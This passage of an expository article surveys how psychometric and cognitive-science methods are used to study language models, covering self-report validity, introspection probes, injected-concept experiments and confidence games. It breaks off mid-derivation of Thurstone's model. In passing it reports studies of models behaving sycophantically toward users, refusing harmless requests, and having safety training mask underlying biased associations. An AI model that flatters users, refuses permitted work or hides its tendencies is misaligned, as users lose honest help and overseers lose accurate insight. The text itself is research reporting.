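# Measuring language models with the methods of cognitive science and psychometrics

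## Treating a language model as an experimental subject

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. The companies behind them know how they trained these networks, but nobody can tell from reading the billions of numbers inside one how it organises what it has learned about animals or musical notes, for example. Some researchers therefore use methods from experimental psychology. They give a model a structured task, such as choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, collect many answers, and infer from the pattern how the model encodes the concepts involved.

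*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed the name that many in the field now use. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 proposal for a science of "machine behaviour" that would study intelligent machines much as ethologists study animals. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, supplies the standards for judging the results.

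### What a tester can see

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text that goes in is the prompt: the question, any examples or instructions, and often a system prompt that the operator of the service has written and the user never sees. The network passes the prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the hidden states, or activations. From the last layer it derives a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

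*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The sampling temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. Suppose the prompt asks whether "cello" or "hammer" is closer to "violin", and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. At 0.5 the split becomes 0.94 to 0.06, at 2 it becomes 0.67 to 0.33, and near zero the answer is almost always "cello". A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution. For exact reproducibility, Hagendorff and colleagues advise a temperature of zero or a fixed random seed, though they warn that the choice of seed can bias a result. They also see value in reporting averages over many samples.

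Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it on a vast body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. If given a questionnaire, a base model may well produce another question instead of an answer. Developers then train the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, which is called instruction tuning, and commonly adjust it again using ratings of its answers. The tuned model is far easier to test, but its answers also reflect what its developers rewarded, which makes it harder to infer from them how the network encodes a concept.

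Developers decide how much of a language model outsiders can inspect. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and record every hidden state. With a closed model, the tester sends prompts and receives text. Some services also let the tester set the temperature or see the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but the company does not share the hidden states. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems release neither the training data nor the weights, so behaviour is often the only evidence outsiders have.

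### Measuring what nobody can observe

Psychologists have long faced a similar restriction, because nobody can observe intelligence, anxiety or a person's concept of a bird. Each is a construct, an unobserved property that a test is meant to measure, and the tester designs tasks whose answers should depend on it. Hagendorff and colleagues reason that a system with representation X should produce behaviour Y, and a system without it should produce behaviour Z. For example, a model asked whether "cello" or "violet" is the closer match to "violin" should pick "cello" if it groups words by meaning and "violet" if it groups them by spelling. Replacing "violet" with "hammer" would make the item much less informative, because both hypotheses might well predict "cello".

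The inference can fail in either direction. A model may produce Y for some reason other than X, and experimental psychologists spend much of their effort on controls that rule out such reasons. A model may also have X but fail to produce Y. People who can add still make mistakes in addition, so psychologists separate competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion. An experiment by McCoy and colleagues, described by Ku and colleagues, shows how large the gap can be in a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29, likely because "30" is much more common in written text. A tester who used only lists of 30 would have concluded that the model could count almost perfectly.

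Two properties decide how much a measurement is worth. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. To check it, a tester might put the same 500 word triplets to a model twice, swapping the order of the options the second time, and count how often the model picks the same word. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, and that evidence comes in several forms:

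- Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods that target the same construct. A model's ratings of how alike two animals are, on a scale from 1 to 7, should yield much the same arrangement of animals as its triplet choices.
- Discriminant evidence is a lack of association where the construct gives no reason for one. A measure of similarity in meaning should not rise because two words share letters.
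- Predictive evidence is success in forecasting something outside the test. If a model's choices place "otter" close to "beaver" and far from "eagle", the model should also confuse otters with beavers more often when it sorts descriptions of animals.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. A model that always picked the word earlier in the alphabet would give the same answers whatever the order of the options, but those answers would carry no information about meaning. A test that is valid for people also may not be valid for a language model. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) mentions a study that reported high psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in GPT models compared with the average scores of a human sample. Psychologists worked out what such scores mean by studying people. Whether the questionnaire items correlate with each other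 in the same way in a language model has to be tested separately.

### From thresholds to mental maps

The oldest methods come from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare weights and found that the smallest difference they could notice grew roughly in proportion to the weight. In a book published in 1860, Gustav Fechner used such thresholds as the units of a scale of sensation. Subjects only had to say, many times over, which of two weights was heavier, and did not have to explain how a feeling of heaviness comes about.

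A century later Roger Shepard, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed how to recover a whole structure from simple judgements. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) describes a computer program that reconstructs the positions of a set of points without knowing the distances between them. The program needs only numbers that rise or fall consistently with distance, so in practice the order of the pairs from most to least alike is enough. According to Davison, in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*, psychologists had a form of the technique from 1938 but did not use it often until after Shepard's paper and another by Kruskal in 1964.

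In the usual procedure, as Ku and colleagues describe it, people judge how alike two colours are, for every pair in a set. The judgements fill a similarity matrix, and multidimensional scaling turns the matrix into a map, which for colours resembles the colour wheel. No participant has to know that the colours form a circle. The method assumes that similarity behaves like distance, but the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances must obey.

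### People's accounts of their own choices

The classic argument against simply asking human subjects what influenced their judgements is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which gathered evidence that people often cannot say. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everybody denied that it had influenced them when interviewers suggested it.

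In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to influence a later answer. The pair "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

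These results leave open where the explanations come from, so Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, had women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating, while a second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence a person. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the second group's guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports were inaccurate (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the second group's guesses were about as inaccurate. The two groups agreed closely on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both were drawing on common theories about what causes what,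 and that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position so as not to look silly, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate. Recent work strengthens those reservations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then say how much each attribute had mattered. The stated weights correlated strongly with the weights that best explained the choices, at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The choosers' reports explained two to five times as much of the variation as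 the estimates of observers who saw all the choices and earned money for accuracy. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds a philosophical objection, arguing that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reach.

People seem able to report how they weighed attributes they were deliberately comparing, but much less able to report an influence they had no reason to suspect. The human evidence therefore does not justify distrusting all self-reports, but the fluency of an explanation does not show whether it is accurate. This matters for language models because their training text contains many explanations people have given for their choices. From that material alone, a model could produce a plausible account of its answers without any access to the computation behind them.

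### The case for machine psychology

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, start from the observation that psychologists developed their behavioural methods for minds whose physical workings they could not reach. Language models present a comparable difficulty, because the networks are enormous and companies rarely disclose how they trained them. The inference, they argue, can follow Bayes' rule whatever the nature of the subject. For two hypotheses about how a system works, H₁ and H₂, and a set of answers D, the rule reads:

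P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The more probable the answers are under one hypothesis than under the other, the more they shift the odds toward it. The formula is the same whether neurons or computer chips produced the answers. But Yax and Palminteri argue that testers should account for a model's *umwelt*, a word from biology for the world as a particular kind of creature perceives it, which differs from a person's. They think it should shape both the tasks that testers set and the hypotheses they consider likely beforehand. For example, a text-only model receives tokens rather than letters on a page or sounds, so a spelling test may measure something different in a model than in a child.

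Ku and colleagues place the methods in a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. Similarity judgements and error patterns are tools for studying representations and procedures, and cognitive psychologists refined them before they had good ways of looking inside the brain. An example from Ku and colleagues shows why methods that don't rely on self-report may be useful. Researchers gave GPT-4 words such as "home", "office", "wedding" and "salary" and had it assign each to "Julia" or "Ben". It often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben, but when they asked it directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping.

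Ku and colleagues infer that training for safe answers had hidden the model's underlying associations. This goes somewhat beyond the data, because both responses are outputs of the same network and the test alone cannot show which is closer to how the network encodes gender. Still, a tester who had relied on the direct question would have missed a regularity, and Ku and colleagues report that the associations also carry through to the model's later decisions.

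Proponents of behavioural experiments on language models think the case for them would hold even if every company opened its models. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that behaviour is what users encounter, and that behavioural experiments remain practical as networks grow. Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* adds that having a model's weights does not necessarily tell anyone how it will respond to a whole class of inputs. An explanation has to compress what it explains, which a complete list of parameters does not do.

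### What the evidence has to settle

Whether these methods work on language models is an empirical question. It depends on whether the measurements are stable, match the model's internals, and predict anything else.

The stability of results is in doubt because small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's output considerably. Hagendorff and colleagues criticize many existing studies for using only a few prompts, often copied word for word from published experiments that may have been in the model's training data. Results can also become outdated as new models are released. Early models showed several of the reasoning biases found in people, but later models largely do not, either because they reason better or because the tests had leaked into their training data.

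Sceptics use the proponents' own Bayesian mathematics to question whether behavioural results match a model's internals. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (2026) argues that behaviour discriminates well between hypotheses about people because decades of research have narrowed the plausible ones and identified nuisance factors, such as lapses of attention. Neither is true for language models, so rival hypotheses often fit the same answers and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule stays near one. Evidence from inside the network should then count for more. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) partly agrees, saying of its own findings that the mechanisms must differ where a model's choices differ from people's, but that similar choices do not imply a shared mechanism. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, however, calls the current methods for reading psychological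 categories out of a network too fragile, and says they should be tied to severe tests of behaviour.

Prediction is the most practical of the three. A map of a model's concepts is of little use if it holds only for the triplets used to draw it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its decisions in problems that each call for a single choice. It leaves open whether the predictions would succeed as well in other kinds of task.

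## What a model's reports about itself measure

Asking a model about itself takes less work than running an experiment, but self-reports are of at least three kinds, and each needs a different check. "I am generally cautious" describes a trait, which a tester can compare with what the model does when it has to take risks. "My interest right now is 7 out of 9" describes a current state, and the only independent evidence about it is in the model's hidden states. "I know the answer to this question" is a claim about knowledge, which a tester can compare with the model's answers or with the probabilities it assigns. A model could pass one of these checks and fail the others.

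### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Most studies of traits in language models use the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate how well short statements describe them, and the ratings add up to a score for each trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave such a questionnaire, and another on self-regulation, to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their scores varied less from run to run. Their scores also correlated with each other much as people's do. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation, and higher neuroticism went with lower self-regulation.

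A psychologist might conclude from these results alone that the questionnaires worked. Han and colleagues then gave 12 tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks that psychologists have linked to the same traits in people. In a card game, each model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, winning points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. In a test of implicit bias, it matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". To measure honesty, the researchers had it answer factual questions, state its confidence, and state it again on review. They then checked whether its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

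Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction found in human research, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance. Instructing models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on their sycophancy (0.03, not significant).

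The Big Five may be part of the problem, since broad traits predict single behaviours poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Much the same team tested this explanation in a follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), using the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from a person's attitudes and intentions towards that action. For example, the model reports whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five item might cover whether it is cautious in general. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

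The sequel covered 11 models and the same four kinds of behaviour. For each model and task, the researchers varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and which of two opposed policies the questions described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They correlated the model's reports with its behaviour across these 54 conditions, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations. The table gives the average correlations, using reported attitude for honesty and reported intention for the other three behaviours. The last column shows how closely the model's behaviour agreed between the two settings.

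| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, which is about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. Big Five scores did not predict these behaviours under the same conditions. The most predictive trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07, and of 88 correlations between traits and tasks, only one was both significant and in the expected direction.

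When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, however, the model's ratings are still in the prompt when it starts the task, and they can act as a weak instruction. The sycophancy results suggest that this happened. Models gave similar self-reports whether the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation or separate ones, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the prompt. For Qwen 235B, sycophancy in one setting correlated −0.96 with sycophancy in the other. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their reports more consistent but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

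When a model reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its answers showed more implicit bias, and this held across conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. The report carries information about the behaviour, but taking it at face value would lead to the wrong prediction.

Both questionnaires were designed for people, but a questionnaire designed for language models showed the same gap between reports and behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or elaborating when nobody asked, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The gap appeared whether people, other language models or automatic measures judged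 the behaviour. The only exception was verbosity, since models that described themselves as wordy tended to be wordy.

### What questionnaires pick up instead

If trait scores mostly do not predict behaviour, something else must account for their stability. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 questionnaires on many different subjects to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the scores. Models at one end readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experience, and models at the other end did not. On many of these items, the models differed less when told to answer as a typical person would. A score that gave such items more weight correlated 0.86 with the main dimension.

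Human raters then judged 289 of the items. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the dimension, and socially desirable items tended to correlate negatively. But six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items correlated with the dimension, so "willingness to claim experiences" only partly describes it.

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, splits the dimension in two and attributes both parts to further training of the base model. In what the paper calls persona installation, developers reward a warm, absorbed and meaning-oriented way of talking, and the model comes to describe itself that way. In attribution gating, training discourages the model from claiming distress, loss of control or a desire for power, though it can still make such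 claims when it simulates a person.

To test the theory, the researchers built the Pinocchio Inventory, which has 24 items for each part. It is reliable by the usual standards. Scores on three versions that shared no wording had an average correlation of 0.84 for the same part and 0.27 for different parts, and scores from 41 models correlated 0.93 with scores from eight months earlier. The quarter of those models with the lowest scores for distress and similar claims endorsed distress items at 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, and at 0.47 when answering as a person. The quarter with the highest scores endorsed them at 0.54 as themselves and 0.58 as a person.

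The researchers then compared 67 base models with their trained versions. Warm self-description rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. Claims of distress barely changed on average (+0.04) but changed a lot in some models, falling from 0.47 to 0.08 in one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger trained models made fewer such claims (a correlation of −0.42 with size), but the correlation was weak among base models (+0.11).

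One weakness in the evidence for persona installation is that the researchers had to force the base models to output a number on the scale, while the trained models answered in the normal chat format. Part of the rise in warmth may therefore come from the difference in format. The link between size and gating does not depend on this comparison, but it emerged during the analysis and the theory did not predict it. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues recommend the inventory for auditing how models present themselves, but say that it cannot show whether models have experiences.

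### Ratings of a current state

A model's rating of its current state needs a different check, because there may be no behaviour to compare it with. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) used linear probes for this. To build a probe, a researcher compares the hidden states a model computes for contrasting texts, such as happy and sad ones, and finds the direction in which they differ. A new hidden state is then scored for how "happy" it is by how far it lies along that direction.

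The main model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, held 40 conversations of ten turns each with a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, Martorell asked it in a separate copy of the conversation to rate one of four states (wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity) from 0 to 9. If the model simply output its most probable digit, it gave the same few numbers almost every time. Martorell therefore calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

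E[rating] = Σᵢ *i* · P(*i*), for *i* = 0 to 9

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8", the simple method of taking the most likely answer always gives 7, but the expected rating is 7.4, which can change as the conversation goes on. Across the four states, expected ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores taken before the question. Martorell also steered the model by adding a probe's direction to its hidden states as it ran, and the ratings shifted as predicted. In a model with 8 billion parameters, probe scores explained up to 93% of the variation in ratings. The paper presented numeric self-report as a viable way to track internal states.

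A later version, titled *Don't Ask*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It covers eight models with up to 27 billion parameters and also reads the probes while the model answers the rating question. Asking the question shifted the state that the probes measure. The ratings mostly reflected this shifted state and did not reliably track the state before the question, which is what a tester wants to know.

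The later version also checks whether a model's ratings are specific to the state being rated and to the model itself. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, ratings were on average more strongly associated with the strongest of the three probes for other states than with the probe for the state being rated. The ratings were not very specific to the model either. A model's ratings of its own state were associated almost as strongly with its ratings of the user's state (0.27 to 0.38) as with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). Larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings were no more specific to the state being rated.

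Steering still changed the ratings in the later version, so the reports depend on something inside the model. The first version treated this dependence, together with the correlation with the matching probe, as enough to show that the rating measures the state. But a rating that responds to several states at once, and to being asked, can meet both conditions without measuring how interested the model was just before the question.

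The probes may also pick up the emotional tone of the text rather than any state of the model, and a probe that reads the hidden states during the answer may partly measure the answer itself. The models were all small by current standards. For much larger models, Martorell cites Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which numeric self-reports of sentiment correlated at most moderately with probes, even though Anthropic took the readings after the question.

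### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can also plant a state in a model and see whether the model reports it, a method Jack Lindsey introduced in 2025. The experimenter subtracts the model's hidden states for neutral prompts from its hidden states for a concept such as "bread", then adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden states at one layer while the model answers a question. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher may be injecting thoughts, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts an answer as introspection only if the model says it noticed something and names the concept or a closely related one.

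Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested separately whether models can detect an injected concept and whether they can name it. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the 80 trials without an injection. But the share of trials in which the model also named the right concept never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

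The wrong guesses were often the same regardless of the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of those cases it was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their errors should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread". The correct answers are not strong evidence of access either, because adding a concept's direction makes a model more likely to talk about that concept anyway. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, it identified the concept correctly much less often.

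Reports of detected injections need careful interpretation, because injection also made Qwen more likely to agree with other odd suggestions. In one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many injection layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald find an effect beyond these controls, but only at some layers and strengths. Some evidence also suggests that the models' answers understate what the network detects. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection, but the later layers reversed this.

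*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a newer task that avoids the bias towards "yes". The experimenter disturbs the model's hidden states for one of several sentences, and the model has to say which one, so a general tendency to agree doesn't help it.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has affected them and then fill in a plausible cause. The "apple" answers make this second step unusually easy to see in the models.

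### Asking what a model knows about language

The comparison is cleaner for knowledge of language, because the probabilities a model assigns to words can be measured directly. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these probabilities with the model's answers to explicit questions. An earlier version of their paper uses the example of a sentence starting "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can feed this fragment to a model and check whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word, or quote the fragment and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its probabilities perfectly, the two methods would agree.

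Hu and Levy tested six models, none more recent than GPT-3.5, on predicting words, choosing the more plausible of two words, and judging grammar. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking the models. Their answers agreed less with the probabilities as the prompts became less like plain word prediction. A model may therefore have learned grammar even if it fails when asked about it. The models also did better when comparing two sentences than when judging one at a time.

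Later work shows that which method is more accurate depends on the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Direct probabilities were more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompted answers were more accurate for models above that. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual items, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the larger models' accuracy when prompted did not show that they were reporting their own probabilities.

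Song and colleagues also asked whether a model has any special access to its own probabilities. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, they calculated its direct preference:

ΔDirect = log *P*(S₁) − log *P*(S₂)

ΔMeta is the preference in a model's prompted answers, calculated from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" and averaged over both orders of the sentences. ΔDirect is the preference in the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves. If model A can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches model B's. But a better match could also arise because A and B know different things, so the best test uses a B that is almost identical to A, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The prompted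 answers reflected real knowledge of English but showed no sign that the model had privileged access to its own workings.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) extends the comparison to emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. All 17 models scored above chance when measured directly by their probabilities, and small models did worse when prompted. But for the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better gave much higher scores than using probabilities.

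Pasternak attributes this to models rarely putting words in capitals or bold without a reason, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them noisy. When Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols instead, both methods became less accurate, but the probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy. This weakens the assumption that probabilities are the true measure and prompted answers are a poor substitute. Pasternak compares the two to speaking and understanding, which draw on overlapping knowledge but are different abilities.

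### Confidence and the Delegate Game

Models can also be wrong about which questions they can answer, and a stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Clinical psychologists have a related problem, because some patients exaggerate or play down their symptoms. Clinical questionnaires therefore include validity scales, which flag distorted patterns of answers before anyone interprets the results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts validity scales to language models.

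Twenty models answered 524 items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Cacioli computed six indices from these choices, including the share of wrong answers that a model kept and the share of right answers that it withdrew, and flagged four models as invalid. One of them, a Qwen reasoning model, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers. In the other 16, the average correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct was only 0.18.

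Cacioli accepts the objection that these choices are trained habits and not reports of anything internal, but replies that the method needs only to establish whether they carry information about correctness. The screen is an imperfect test of this. In a check with artificial response patterns, it passed one that kept 80% of answers at random, so a model can pass without giving any useful information. It can also reject a model whose choices are highly informative, such as DeepSeek-R1, for which the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct was −0.80. Reversing DeepSeek-R1's choices would identify its errors far better than the passing models' choices identify theirs.

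*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, in which the model is never asked how confident it is. The approach comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial. A test of several hundred questions first establishes which ones the model can answer. In the game, the model sees questions from the test again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, trying to maximize the pair's total number of correct answers. The prompt includes a record of earlier rounds that shows how good the teammate is. A model that can use some internal signal of confidence should delegate the questions it got wrong on the test.

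A model might also delegate questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and other visible cues and, where possible, for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The study covered 17 models or modes, with models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Many still showed a significant correlation between getting a question right on the test and answering it in the game, though it was weak, at most 0.3. Getting a question right is a rough measure of confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. The spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options is a finer measure, and using it raised the highest correlation to nearly 0.5.

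The models did not use this signal well. Visible cues often predicted delegation as strongly as confidence did, and some cues misled the models. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

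The game's measure of metacognition also depends on the scoring method. In an interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, eight of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual ones. Some failures came from delegating too often or too rarely, which can hide metacognitive ability. When the report scored how well each decision to delegate matched the model's earlier result, most models showed some metacognitive ability on both sets of questions.

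In Ackerman's second game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but isn't shown that answer, and has to give a different one. To change its answer deliberately, it must predict what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the answer had been lost, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible improvement. For three OpenAI models, none of the alternative explanations (guessing, picking implausible options or adding randomness) could account for the results on both sets of questions.

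### The case for self-report

Some self-reports agree with behavior measured outside the questionnaire. Attitudes to honesty predicted calibrated answers even in separate conversations, and self-rated verbosity matched observed verbosity. Martorell also cites Serapio-García and colleagues, who found that personality scores became more reliable and valid as models grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters. They validated the scores against other questionnaires and the models' generated text. This shows that a model can sustain a style, but not that its scores predict behavior in other tasks, such as how much risk it takes in a card game.

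The stronger argument is that training can improve self-reports. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, which Song and colleagues describe, models learned to predict features of their own responses, such as the second character of what they would output for a given prompt. After this training, they predicted their own responses better than other models trained on the same facts did. Song and colleagues object that the other models differed in many ways, so the advantage might not require introspection. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models could then describe their code as insecure, although nobody had trained them to do so. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report how much weight they gave to different attributes in their decisions, and the reports were accurate. Morris and colleagues found that people are also good at this kind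 of report.

These experiments show no general barrier to language models reporting accurately on themselves. They give no more reason to trust the self-reports of other models that haven't been trained for accuracy, and a developer who trains a model to report on itself still needs an independent measurement to know which answers to reward. Ordinary post-training can make self-reports less accurate, as the findings on claims of distress suggest.

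### Why a similarity judgement is different

When a model picks "cello" over "hammer" as the closer match to "violin", it is giving a verbal answer to a prompt, shaped by the same training as its rating of its own caution. But testers use the two answers differently. They normally treat the self-rating as a claim about the model, which is useful only if it is true. The choice of "cello" is a claim about instruments, and testers infer how the model organises concepts from many such choices, just as Ackerman infers confidence from many decisions to delegate.

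The task also requires the model to use the construct being measured. To choose sensibly between "cello" and "hammer", the model has to draw on something it has learned about violins, whereas it can rate its own caution without having to decide whether to take a risk. Developers have reasons to care whether a model says it is distressed, but few have reasons to care whether it places otters nearer to beavers than to seals, so there is usually less of a preferred answer on the task.

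A similarity judgement may still not reveal how the model encodes concepts when it is doing something else. Song and colleagues found that models' explicit judgements about sentences agreed only weakly with the probabilities the same models assigned to them. Explicit judgements about words might diverge from ordinary use in the same way. Ratings on a numerical scale may also bunch at a few values, as Martorell's did. Researchers can treat self-descriptions as behaviour too. Plisiecki and colleagues do this when they look for patterns across hundreds of items without taking any single one literally. A triplet choice has the advantage that its literal content is not about the model.

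## How comparisons are turned into a map of concepts

Mapping a model's concepts takes thousands of choices like the one between "cello" and "hammer", and a mathematical account of how those choices arise. The standard methods all assume that the subject has one fixed similarity structure and that each answer is a noisy measurement of it. They differ in the questions they use, how they treat the noise and the kind of space they fit, and each of these decisions adds another assumption.

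### Placing items on a line

The simplest map is a line, such as a scale of animal sizes. To build one, a tester asks a subject which animal in each pair is larger. Perfectly consistent answers would give only the animals' order. The tester can estimate the spacing from inconsistent answers, because a subject should confuse two animals more often the closer together they are on the scale.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a model in 1927. Each item *i* produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next around an average, *s*ᵢ, and the subject picks whichever item makes the larger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary independently, follow normal distributions and all have the same standard deviation σ, then:

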